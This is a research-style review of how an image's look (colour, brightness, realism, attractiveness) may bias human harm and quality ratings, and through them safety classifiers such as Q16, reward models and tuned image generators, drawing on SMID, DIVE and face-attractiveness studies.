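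More drastic changes to the images show how much the ratings depend on content. *The role of low-level image features in the affective categorization* compared ratings of intact mutilation scenes with ratings of two altered versions that broke up the scene. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral, the intact scenes averaged 2.08 and the altered versions 3.64 and 3.79. Breaking up the scene therefore moved the average rating a little over halfway to neutral. Colour and texture may account for some of the remaining unpleasantness, but viewers may also have recognized parts of the scene or simply disliked the distortion.

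Salerno (2017), in *Seeing red*, found that gruesome photographs increased convictions through disgust when they were in colour but not when they were in black and white. Participants judged the defendant and weren't asked whether the photograph itself was harmful. Colour might also influence raters who mark images as unsafe, especially if the instructions mention discomfort, but that would need its own test.

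Content moderators offer a more direct comparison because their job is to decide whether material breaks a rule. *Testing stylistic interventions to reduce emotional impact of content moderation workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) tested greyscale and blurring with moderators doing live reviews, and measured review quality, review speed and the moderators' mood. Greyscale eased the emotional impact of the work, but moderators found a full blur difficult to use.

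*Fast, accurate, and healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) tested six interfaces with online workers. Interactive blurring, which let workers reveal parts of an image as needed, reduced the emotional impact without making them slower or less accurate. This suggests that people can feel less distress and still classify images correctly. The result is weaker evidence about style, because blurring hides content and the workers could uncover it.

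Accuracy can also stay the same when the rated severity changes. Suppose a moderator rates a bloody photograph 9 out of 10 for harm in colour and 6 in greyscale, and the rule is to remove anything above 5. The photograph is removed both times, so accuracy doesn't change. But the 3-point drop would appear in the labels of a dataset that records harm scores, and it could change which image is preferred in a dataset of preference pairs.

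The effect of realism is even less clear. Van Dongen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which unpleasant pictures produced a weaker brain response when people believed the pictures came from a film, which would mean that nobody was really hurt. But the experiment measured brain responses rather than judgments of harm, and the pictures looked the same in both conditions. No known experiment compares how harmful people judge a violent scene to be when it is shown as a photograph and as a painting or cartoon, with everything else held constant.

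The experiments offer suggestive evidence for the first link. Brightness affects how positively people evaluate a picture, an art label can affect how much they like it, and expectation affects moral judgment. Extending any of these findings to harm labels is still an inference.

### How Q16 turns moral ratings into a safety score

Q16 is named after Question 16 in *Datasheets for Datasets*, a template that helps developers document their training data. The question asks whether a dataset contains material that might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting built the classifier to help answer it for datasets too large for people to inspect (*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, 2022). They used it to search ImageNet and OpenImages, two datasets widely used in computer vision.

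The question combines a judgment (is this offensive?) with a feeling (does this cause anxiety?), and the training labels match neither exactly. Schramowski and colleagues used SMID's morality scale, treating pictures with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and those above 3.5 as acceptable, and leaving out the rest. A photograph of an earthquake's victims could therefore cause a lot of anxiety without getting a strongly negative label, because raters saw nobody to blame.

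Q16 doesn't learn to see from SMID. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of images and captions to place each image near the text that describes it. CLIP converts an image into a vector v, a list of several hundred numbers. Training leaves CLIP unchanged and adjusts only two further vectors, p_unsafe and p_safe, until the inappropriate photographs lie closer to the first and the acceptable ones closer to the second. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the score is

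score = τ · v · (p_unsafe − p_safe)

where τ is a fixed scaling factor. Q16 labels the image inappropriate if the score is above zero.

This simple form makes the effect of a change in style easy to write down. If turning a photograph grey changes its vector from v to v′, the score changes by

τ · (v′ − v) · (p_unsafe − p_safe)

Converting an image to greyscale changes its score, even though the content is the same, unless the image's vector moves at right angles to the direction that separates unsafe from safe.

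CLIP's vectors contain information about style. Captions often mention that a picture is a watercolour or a black-and-white photograph, so representing style helps CLIP match images to captions, and some aesthetic predictors use only CLIP's vectors as input. Q16 could also use this information, depending on whether style helps predict the SMID labels.

### Whether Q16 learned the look

When the association is weak, a classifier gains little from relying on appearance, particularly if it can recognize a weapon or an injury. *MoralNet* (Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this from a different model trained on SMID. The team adapted an older image-recognition network to sort the photographs into ten moral categories, such as care, harm, loyalty and betrayal, and tested it on 589 pictures held out from training. It was right 27.4% of the time, compared with 23.6% for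 a simpler model given only the objects likely to be in each picture. Models that used only colours, or only the balance of coarse and fine detail, had "minimal predictive utility".

That makes it unlikely that colour accounts for most of the variation in SMID's moral ratings. But there is no obvious reason why colour would distinguish loyalty from fairness. Q16's task of separating good from bad is easier, and brightness might help more with it. A cue that is nearly useless on its own can also decide the result when an image's content is unclear.

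One reason Q16 might rely on appearance more than the overall association suggests is that its training data leaves out the middle of the rating scale. Suppose brightness has a correlation of 0.1 with the moral rating and both follow a bell curve. If the photographs were split into a better-rated and a worse-rated half, the two groups would differ in average brightness by 0.16 standard deviations. Dropping the middle third raises the difference to 0.22. The cue is still weak, but it is more than a third stronger than with an even split.

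The dataset is also small. Bombari and Mondelli found that ordinary regression learns almost no reliance on an imperfect surface cue, but this result requires plenty of data. SMID has fewer than 3,000 photographs, Q16 used only some of them, and each CLIP vector has hundreds of entries, so a classifier can learn accidental patterns as well as real ones. Keeping CLIP fixed limits how much Q16 can learn, which should help, but Q16 could still learn a direction that mixes moral content with mood or lighting.

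A yes-or-no threshold can then turn a small shift in scores into a noticeable change in the number of images flagged. Imagine 1,000 harmful images whose Q16 scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If Q16 flags every score above 0, it would flag about 690 of them. If a new style lowered every score by 0.2, it would flag about 620. The measured amount of harmful content would fall by about a tenth, even though the images show the same things.

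This matters because researchers use Q16 to compare generators. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) gave generators a set of prompts likely to produce inappropriate images and counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or a nudity detector flagged it. Other teams have since used the same approach to evaluate their safety methods. If Q16 is sensitive to style, a method that makes images brighter or more painterly could appear to reduce harm more than it does, even if the generator learned nothing from Q16.

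No known study has run Q16 on recoloured or restyled copies of the same images. UnsafeBench, a benchmark for safety classifiers, compares Q16's performance on photographs and AI-generated pictures, but the two sets differ in content as well as style.

The missing test would be inexpensive because SMID is public. Researchers could make a greyscale, a darker and a painted copy of each photograph and measure how much Q16's score changes, separately for moral and immoral scenes. They would also need people who hadn't seen the originals to rate the morality of the copies. If painting a scene changed the average human rating by a tenth of a standard deviation and Q16's score by three tenths, the classifier would be amplifying a bias in human judgment. If Q16's score changed but the human ratings didn't, the bias would have come from the choice of photographs or from CLIP.

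## Harm ratings of generated images in the DIVE dataset

Raters for DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation) judged the harmfulness of images made by text-to-image models, so the dataset is closer than SMID to the data that safety tuning uses. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the dataset, which a team at Google built to study how judgments of harm differ between groups of people. It gives only indirect evidence about the first link, from look to label, because the team didn't vary the look of any image.

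### Images from a public contest

DIVE's 1,000 prompt–image pairs come from a contest that Quaye, Parrish and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024). Participants tried to write harmless-sounding prompts that produced harmful images. For each prompt, the contest site showed up to 12 images, which in the first round came from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Participants submitted the images they considered harmful, and five professional raters trained in safety policy judged each submission.

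Style and type of harm were already linked in the contest prompts. Quaye and colleagues calculated which words occurred with each type of harm more often than chance would predict. For sexual images, the top words included "artstation", "illustration", "render" and the names of several artists. For violent images, they included "red", "ketchup" and "wine". The sexual images therefore probably look like digital art more often than the violent ones do. Some of this link may reflect the habits of a few people. One participant submitted 566 pairs, more than a third of the first round, although the team limited that person's share in its analyses.

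Many participants asked for things that look like blood. One prompt in DIVE is "elephant slumbered in a pool of red paint". A rater who relies on the image rather than the prompt may see a dead animal instead of paint. Converting the image to greyscale would probably make it seem less violent, but this wouldn't show that raters are biased against red, because the colour makes the paint look like blood.

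Like ImageReward's rule on nudity, the contest's definition of violent imagery makes the label depend partly on style. The definition covers "vivid, brutal and realistic acts of violence, blood, or injury", so it may exclude a cartoon stabbing.

Rastogi and colleagues chose 300 sexually explicit pairs, 250 violent ones and 450 showing bias, such as stereotypes or hate symbols. They divided these into 19 combinations of harm and topic, such as bias about religion or violence involving animals. Within each combination, they preferred pairs with the most even split among six votes, one from the participant who submitted the image and five from the policy-trained raters. In the final set, 527 pairs had two to four "unsafe" votes. In another 366, only the participant had called the image unsafe.

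### Who found the images harmful

The team recruited raters in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. It formed 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnic categories. Each person rated about 50 prompt-image pairs. The prompt appeared first, and the rater had to press a button to see the image. Raters then scored how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it, both on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful).

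After the team excluded 70 people for low-quality work, 637 raters and 31,980 responses remained, with about 32 responses per pair. Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025) lists 35,164 ratings from the same raters. The difference is almost exactly five ratings per person, which matches the five harmless images that everyone rated as an attention check.

Individual raters often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.24, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Low agreement is unsurprising for images chosen because people had disagreed about them. The averages are much more stable. If 0.24 is taken as the reliability of one rating, the formula used for SMID gives 32 ratings a combined reliability of

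32 × 0.24 / (1 + 31 × 0.24) ≈ 0.91

DIVE's average ratings are therefore precise enough to compare with the images' visual properties.

| Raters | Mean harm to self | Mean harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
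| Aged 28–43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.96 | 1.27 |

Rastogi and colleagues compared groups by the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference. They adjusted for the image's topic and the raters' other characteristics. For harm to oneself, the probability that a woman gives a higher score than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater gives a higher score than a White rater was 0.57. For harm to others, the probabilities were 0.52 and 0.53. The youngest and oldest groups hardly differed on either question.

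These differences are modest, and people within a group also disagreed with one another. Some narrower groups agreed more among themselves. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, and the ratio for Black raters aged 28 to 43 was about 1.3. For women as a whole, it was only 1.04.

The differences can change which images count as unsafe. The team simulated evaluations in which five people from one group and five people from outside it rated each image. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 bias images that the other panel would probably have passed.

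None of this shows whether some groups react more strongly than others to an image's look. But every group rated nearly all the images, so a group that rates harshly couldn't have made dark images seem more harmful just by rating more of them.

### How trained raters and AI models compared

The policy-trained raters and DIVE's raters disagreed most about bias. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) report in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, an earlier paper on the same ratings, that most policy-trained raters judged an image safe and the larger pool judged it unsafe for about a quarter of the images. The trained raters also called some violent images unsafe that the larger pool did not. There was a similar disagreement about bias in the first round of the contest, where participants reported stereotypes or bias in 407 submissions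 but three or more trained raters agreed in only three.

The team's selection of images for DIVE exaggerates the disagreement. Judging by the published vote counts, a majority of policy-trained raters called the image unsafe in about 53% of the original contest pairs, but in only 24% of the pairs in DIVE. By favouring split votes and including many bias images, the team left out most of the cases the trained raters had found clearly unsafe. The remaining disagreement could come from policy training or from the raters' backgrounds, and the team had no demographic information about the trained raters that might help separate the two.

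Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether a small AI model could imitate the different groups. The correlation between its scores and the human ratings was about 0.02 when the instructions didn't mention a group and 0.23 when they did. But only the instructions that named a group explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, so some or all of the improvement may come from that explanation.

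### Signs that appearance affected the ratings

The dataset has 22 fields describing the raters, the prompts and the answers, but none records an image's medium, colour, lighting or composition, or which generator made it. The closest thing to a style label is "Artistic", one of the topics for sexually explicit images. Its 50 pairs include the prompt "mythological females in the style of artgerm", which names a digital artist. Comparing these pairs with other explicit ones wouldn't isolate style, because the subjects differ too.

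The raters' comments offer some evidence that image quality affected the harm ratings. Rastogi and colleagues count 5,372 free-text comments in the dataset. In the earlier paper, they used a language model to summarize comments from Black, East Asian and White women, and "disturbing image distortions" was a common concern alongside sexual content, stereotypes and violence. So some raters seem to have counted a badly drawn face or body as part of an image's harm. A generator tuned on such ratings could score as safer by drawing bodies more accurately.

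Neither paper reports how many comments mention distortion, or whether images described as distorted received higher harm scores. According to the earlier paper, only 8.4% of ratings came with a comment, and people who comment may notice different things from those who don't. Distortion is also a defect rather than a style, so the comments provide little evidence about whether a painting seems less harmful than a photograph.

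Poor image quality could also prevent a rater from giving a score. People who answered "Unsure" to the first question had to choose a reason, and one option was that they couldn't make sense of the image, for example because of its poor quality. Leaving these people out can bias the average. Suppose 24 people see a wound in a blurry image and give it a 3, while eight can't tell what it shows and choose "Unsure". The average is 3. If those eight had scored it 0, the average would have been 2.25. The dataset records the reasons, so researchers could check how often this happened and with which images.

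The prompt may also have influenced the scores, since raters always saw it before the image. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the prompt's effect from the image's. In the first round of the contest, the policy-trained raters judged the prompts as well as the images. The published figures imply that they called the image unsafe for about 82% of the prompts they considered unsafe, compared with 60% of those they considered safe. Unsafe prompts may produce more harmful images, but a suggestive prompt may also make an ambiguous image look more harmful.

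### A reanalysis of DIVE

Researchers could use DIVE to test whether an image's look predicts its harm ratings. The ratings are public, and Google shares the images on request. Average brightness and saturation can be calculated directly from the pixels. Realism would need a new group of raters or a classifier, and an aesthetic predictor could supply a score for beauty. A suitable model for the rating that person j gives image i would be

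rating_ij = topic_i + b₁·brightness_i + b₂·saturation_i + b₃·realism_i + b₄·beauty_i + rater_j + image_i + error_ij

The topic term restricts comparisons to images of the same harm and topic. The rater term accounts for some people rating more harshly than others, and the image term for anything else that makes an image seem more or less harmful. The four b's are the results of interest. If b₁ is negative, for example, brighter images receive lower harm ratings than darker ones on the same topic.

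Despite the 31,980 responses, the effective sample for these questions is 1,000 images, because each image has only one brightness. That is still enough for a simple correlation of about 0.06 between brightness and an image's average rating to be statistically significant. Within a single topic of 50 images, the correlation would have to reach about 0.28 to be significant.

If dark images raised ratings of harm to oneself more than ratings of harm to others, this would suggest that darkness affects raters' own feelings more than their view of what others would find harmful. Researchers could also test whether realism matters more to some groups than to others.

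The main weakness is that images on the same topic can show very different things. One violent category ranges from road accidents to tornadoes. Suppose lighting has no effect on raters, but a severe injury adds 2 points to a rating. If 70% of the dark images and 30% of the bright ones show severe injuries, the dark images will score 0.8 points higher on average. The analysis would wrongly attribute this difference to darkness.

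Choosing images that raters disagree about can instead hide a real bias. For example, harmful content and darkness might each add one point to an image's score. If researchers keep only the borderline images with a score of 1, every dark image left will have safe content and every bright one will have harmful content. All of them will receive the same rating, so darkness will seem to make no difference. DIVE's selection was much less strict, but it could still weaken the apparent effect of style.

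The full contest dataset would avoid this second problem, since raters trained on the policy cast five votes on each of its more than 5,000 pairs. But it still includes only images that a participant had considered harmful, and its votes are less detailed than DIVE's five-point ratings.

Data from the contest could also be used to measure content separately. Participants had to rewrite their prompts to describe the harm in the image, so "sleeping horse in ketchup" might become "dead horse in blood". Other people could rate how harmful these descriptions are without seeing the pictures. Adding their ratings to the model would distinguish a dark picture of a minor injury from a dark picture of a death. The correction would be imperfect because the participants had seen the images, and the look of an image may have influenced how they described it.

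Even a perfect description of a bias image might not show whether raters were responding to harm or to style, because the style can be part of the harm. For example, a generator may draw people from a poor country in drab colours against a dirty background, and raters who object to the drabness may be objecting to the stereotype.

Restyling some of DIVE's images, as proposed for SMID's photographs, would give a clearer answer. Each new rater would see only one version of any image. Adding harmless images in the same styles would complete the two-by-two test of harm and style.

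### Beauty prompts and NSFW ratings

*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, November 2025) reports that prompts with negative descriptions of a person's appearance consistently produced images with higher NSFW ratings, though its published figures only partly support this claim. Such a pattern might mean that unattractive people look less "safe" to raters, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of appearance on raters.

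The team generated 5,984 images of men, women and non-binary people, using two image generators and descriptions that a language model had sorted into positive, neutral and negative. For each of 1,200 of these images, three people answered eight questions, including one that rated nudity or sexualization from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (NSFW). The 60 raters lived in the United Kingdom and used visual social media. The team sought women and non-binary people aged 18 to 35, but the published participant table lists all 60 as women. The raters' agreement on the NSFW question was 0.57, much higher than DIVE's 0.24. However, the NSFW question is narrower than a question about harm, and the team didn't choose the images for being contentious.

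The content of the images changed along with the wording of the prompts. Negative descriptions included "overweight", "bony", "flabby" and "unkempt", while neutral ones included "formal" and "casual". These words can alter a person's body, clothes and pose in the image. A generator might show bare skin to depict a flabby stomach, and raters would be right to give that image a higher NSFW score. The raters also saw the short prompt above each image, so the words could have influenced them directly. Style in the sense of medium varied little by design, because every request to the generators began by asking for a realistic photo.

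The direction of the reported effect is also uncertain. For both men and women, the average NSFW ratings for negative and neutral prompts differed by a little under half a point. Dinkar and colleagues conclude that the negative prompts scored higher, but they used a function from the statistics package statsmodels that reports the second group's average minus the first's. The blog post *Multiple Comparison and Tukey HSD or why statsmodels is awful* (2013) shows this with an example where the first group averages 2.0, the second averages 3.5, and the function returns 1.5.

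The table of NSFW results lists negative prompts first and neutral prompts second, and the differences for men and women are positive. If the table follows the package's convention of subtracting the first group from the second, the neutral prompts had the higher NSFW ratings. The results for the other questions don't establish whether it does. Under that convention, positive prompts for women gave less "exaggeratedly ugly" images than negative prompts did, as expected, but the images also looked less like they had a beauty filter, which is surprising. The individual ratings would show whether the table follows the convention.

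The table doesn't show a simple link between ugliness and NSFW ratings. Ratings for negative and positive prompts didn't differ significantly for men, women or non-binary people. Ratings for negative and neutral prompts didn't differ significantly for non-binary people either, with a gap of only 0.01 points. At most, neutral descriptions of men and women received different ratings from some of the other descriptions, and the change in content could explain that without any bias among the raters.

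## A bias toward attractive faces, from raters to generators

SMID and DIVE contain people's judgments of images, but neither shows what a generator would learn from them. The study of attractive faces by Mannering and colleagues traces a bias from raters into generators. Its raters judged image quality, though, so the results can't show whether a bias in safety labels would spread the same way.

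Attractiveness is a trait of the person in the picture, so it isn't strictly style. It still works as a surface cue for quality, even though a sharp, undistorted picture of a plain face is as good as one of a beautiful face.

### Ranking faces that were secretly real

The team recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each person ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. Participants believed that all the faces were computer-generated, but two in each set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Real photographs don't have the misshapen eyes and teeth of some generated faces, so a consistent preference for one photograph over another probably comes from something other than image quality.

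After the ranking, participants rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. For each participant, the team subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked real face in each set from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged the differences. If attractiveness played no part in the rankings, these averages would centre on zero. They were significantly above zero both for participants asked to rank by "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018) and for those asked to rank by "aesthetic preference" (p = 0.0006).

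A simulated leaderboard gives a better idea of the size of the bias than these p-values, which don't measure it. Public leaderboards often rank generators by Elo rating, which converts wins and losses into points. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate 10,000 contests between real and generated faces. When the generated faces were much more attractive (67.9 against 34.1), they led by 124 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were somewhat more attractive (63.5 against 53.7), they led by only 12 points, or about 52% of comparisons. The team chose the faces to create these gaps in attractiveness, so the simulation shows that a leaderboard could be distorted but doesn't measure how distorted any existing one is.

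The direction of causation is less certain than the association. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, and someone who has just ranked a face first may rate it as more attractive to be consistent. Asking a separate group to rate attractiveness would remove this problem.

### How much the question matters

The bias was larger under the aesthetic wording than under the fidelity wording (p = 0.028), but the evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence that a bias exists. The test was one-sided, so it could detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056. The 47 participants were also split between the two wordings, so each group was small.

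Raters who try to follow an instruction to judge fidelity may still favour attractive faces, because people use beauty as a clue to whether a face is real. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, 150 people rated 109 photographs of real faces, were told that some were AI-generated, and then judged which ones were. According to PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds*, men more often judged attractive faces to be real, while women more often judged both very attractive and very unattractive faces to be real.

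The rating procedure may matter as well as the wording. ImageReward's raters describe and score each image before ranking. Mannering and colleagues suggest this may keep raters' attention on quality and slow them down. In their study, people who took longer showed less bias, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant. Nobody has tested whether asking about harm instead of quality would weaken the influence of attractiveness further.

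### Reward models score the same cue

To test the second link, the team took 100 CelebA-HQ portraits and used an image-editing model to change one attribute at a time, such as hair colour, age or attractiveness. They edited each portrait four times for each of 40 attributes, at random strengths, which gave 16,000 images. Reward models scored every image paired with the caption "a photo of a face". If a model's score rises with the strength of the attractiveness edit, the model is probably biased toward attractive faces.

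| Reward model | Correlation of score with attractiveness | Strongest correlation with another attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby, −0.58 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young, 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face, 0.47 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose, 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes, −0.39 |

Attractiveness had the strongest or joint-strongest correlation in every model except ImageReward. Developers built several of these reward models by training CLIP on human preferences. Attractiveness wasn't among the top five attributes for CLIP itself, which suggests that preference training introduced the bias.

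The correlations generally became smaller when a language model wrote a specific caption for each image, and ImageReward's disappeared. ImageReward's low correlation fits the finding about wording, because its instructions put little emphasis on personal taste. But the reward models differ in much more than their instructions, and comparing five models can't show which difference is responsible.

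An edit meant to change only attractiveness may also change a face's apparent age, its makeup or the quality of the image. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge this and check their result on unedited photographs. They focus on HPSv3 because it is the only one of the five models trained on real photographs as well as generated images. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 on both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of portraits rated for beauty. A correlation of 0.35 means that attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores.

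They also ran a LASSO regression, which predicts the score from all 40 attributes and drops the less useful ones as a penalty increases. Attractiveness stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attribute, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25. Attractiveness was therefore the best single predictor among the labelled attributes, but some of the association could come from unlabelled qualities such as lighting and focus if attractive celebrities also tend to have better photographers.

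### Generators produce more of it

For the third link, the team tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a small face generator with PickScore. Both runs used methods that, like ReFL, send the gradient of the reward score back into the generator. A separate model predicted the attractiveness of 5,000 generated faces after each of three rounds of training. In both runs, the average predicted attractiveness rose as training went on, and the faces became younger and more often female.

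The tuned faces also had fewer visible defects, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise in reward came from better image quality and how much from more attractive faces. Some of the rise in predicted attractiveness may come from having fewer defects, since a face with misshapen eyes is unlikely to score well for beauty.

One test used ReNO, which changes only the starting noise, with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The reward model HPSv2.1 guided the search for 20 steps. For the generator PixArt-α, the average predicted attractiveness of the images rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their HPSv2.1 score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348, although HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward images that match the prompt. For another generator, SDXL-Turbo, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

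In a smaller run with 300 images and three different prompts, by a classifier's labels, 61 faces also changed from male to female and only three from female to male. HPSv2.1 may therefore reward youth and femininity as well as beauty, and the attractiveness predictor can't separate the three if its own training data links them.

That predictor was trained on CelebA and SCUT-FBP5500, and it matched CelebA's attractive-or-not labels 81% of the time. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared three automated measures, two of them trained on the same two sources, with ratings from 550 people and found correlations of only 0.48 to 0.61. Across three successive versions of Midjourney, the attractiveness gap between generated and photographed faces shrank according to the automated measures but grew according to the human raters. A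 jump from 0.15 to 0.87 is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but smaller changes in predicted attractiveness need confirmation from human raters.

Alvero and colleagues also tested widely used generators with prompts that never mentioned looks. People rated the faces from all 23 generators with enough rated images as more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

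Preference tuning is a plausible cause. Mannering and colleagues found that at least ten of the 18 open-weight models on one popular leaderboard in August 2026 had gone through it. But generators also differ in their training images and in how developers filter them, and Alvero and colleagues couldn't separate these influences. A generator trained mostly on advertising and celebrity photographs might produce attractive faces without preference tuning.

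### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from reward scores after training. If S is the original score and A is the predicted attractiveness of the face, the corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀·A + β₁

When a reward model favours attractive faces, β₀ is negative. Suppose β₀ = −1, an attractive face with A = 0.9 scores 8.0, and a plain one with A = 0.4 scores 7.5. The correction subtracts 0.9 from the first score and 0.4 from the second, so both become 7.1. The constant β₁ shifts every score equally.

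The team chose the two numbers by minimizing

loss = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ·I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. In the second, I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score. It measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and is zero when the two are independent. A larger λ removes more of the bias but changes the scores more.

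For each of five generators, the team fitted the correction on 1,000 images and tested it on 9,000 others. HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of generator and reward model, correlations that had been as high as 0.35 fell to 0.11 or less.

The formula keeps most of the information in the score. Attractiveness had a correlation of 0.33 with the score, so removing the entire straight-line relationship would remove only 0.33², or about 11%, of the variation in scores. But adding a multiple of A can't remove a curved relationship, such as a reward model favouring moderately attractive faces over both extremes.

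Developers could apply the same method to darkness in safety scores. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.4 on harm and 0.8 on darkness, a full correction fitted on equal numbers of all four image types would cancel the penalty on darkness and leave the 0.4 on harm. Tuning with β = 1 would keep dark images at half of the output, but harmful images would still make up 40%, because the correction doesn't restore the weight that harm should have had. Tuning harder, with β = 0.2, would reduce harmful images to 12% with no loss of dark ones, whereas tuning to 12% on the uncorrected score eliminated nearly all dark images.

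The correction depends heavily on the images used to fit it. In the original training pairs, every dark image is harmful, so making the score independent of darkness on them would give a harmful dark image the same score as a safe bright one, and a safe dark image a higher score than either. The attractiveness correction has a milder version of this problem. If a generator's more attractive faces are also better drawn, the correction subtracts some credit for good drawing.

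*SteerRM* (2026) describes similar corrections for text, which adjust language reward models' scores after the fact, including by regression on surface features. All such methods depend on knowing which feature to remove, and even that may not be enough. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested two methods that remove named attributes from CLIP's image vectors, using pictures of cars with two misleading cues. A simple classifier's accuracy fell from 81.2% on the untouched vectors to 67.9% and 76.6% after the two methods had removed the correct attributes. On the hardest combination of cues, it fell from 38.7% to 17.7% and 21.0%. The two CLIP methods alter the vectors rather than a final score, so the attractiveness correction may not fail in the same way.

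Another gap is that Mannering and colleagues tested the attractiveness correction only on scores and didn't tune a generator with it. Tuning searches for whatever scores highest, so it could exploit the bias that remains. It could also find faces that people find beautiful but the predictor doesn't rate highly, which would avoid the deduction. Because the images change during tuning, a correction fitted at the start may no longer be accurate by the end.

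### Whether beauty lowers judged harm

The bias in quality rankings resembles the attractiveness halo effect, which Gulati (2025) defines as the tendency to associate positive traits with attractive people even when their looks are irrelevant. If the effect extended to judgments of harm, raters might call a violent image less harmful because the people in it are attractive.

Most research on the halo concerns traits. In *Reevaluating the beautiful is moral stereotype*, Bocian, Szekely-Copîndean and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States and Poland how ethical, principled, honest and trustworthy they found the people in photographs. Highly attractive faces scored about 0.3 standard deviations above moderately attractive ones in both countries, but the difference was significant only for women's faces. Much of the effect seemed to arise because participants liked the attractive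 faces more and thought better of those they liked. Bocian and colleagues also cite an older review of 76 studies, in which attractiveness had a weak effect on judgments of integrity and none on judgments of concern for others.

The effect on trust may also level off among faces that are all attractive, as many generated faces are. *What is beautiful is still good* (Gulati, Martinez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) used AI beauty filters to study the halo effect with 2,748 participants. According to a summary from the researchers' institute, ELLIS Alicante (2024), the filters weakened the link between attractiveness and perceived trustworthiness.

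Generators can also reproduce the halo effect. In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 associates attractiveness with positive traits. Mannering and colleagues found some evidence that faces that seemed more trustworthy also tended to place higher in their rankings, though it was weaker than the evidence for attractiveness.

None of this is evidence about harm, since a rater can find a man's face trustworthy and still see that he is stabbing someone. Studies of guilt and punishment are more relevant because they ask people to judge an act, but their results are mixed. In *Defendant's Attractiveness as a Factor in the Outcome of Criminal Trials*, Stewart (1980) had observers rate the attractiveness of 74 defendants in real trials. The more attractive defendants received lighter sentences but were no less likely to be convicted.

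Two recent experiments found no significant effect of attractiveness on judgments of guilt. In *The relationship between facial attractiveness and perceived guilt across types of crime* (Kramer, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023), 83 people watched short courtroom clips of 60 men and judged whether each was guilty of a robbery, a sexual assault or a murder. The men's attractiveness, rated by a separate group, made no significant difference to the verdicts. In *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* (Makin, Taylor and Macpherson, 2025), 302 students judged a case of plagiarism illustrated with an attractive or an unattractive face. The face had no detectable effect on judgments of guilt, punishment or the seriousness of the offence. Seriousness is the closest of these to a harm rating, and the data on it were about seven times as likely if the face had no effect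 as if it had one. Makin and colleagues add that journals may publish halo effects more readily than null results, which would make the halo effect look stronger than it is.

Beauty might instead make a victim's harm seem worse. In *Face beauty or soul beauty?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2022) showed students videos of actors hurting themselves in everyday accidents. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the pain of attractive actors at 4.72 and that of less attractive ones at 4.38. In a second experiment, the ratings were closer, at 4.99 and 4.89. Only eight actors appeared in the videos, so the attractive ones may have acted pain more convincingly. Zhu and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found the opposite.

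In *Narrow Prototypes and Neglected Victims*, Goh, Bandt-Law and colleagues found that participants considered sexual harassment less psychologically harmful when the victim didn't fit the common image of a typical woman. That image includes attractiveness, but also feminine features, interests and behaviour, so the result can't be attributed to attractiveness alone.

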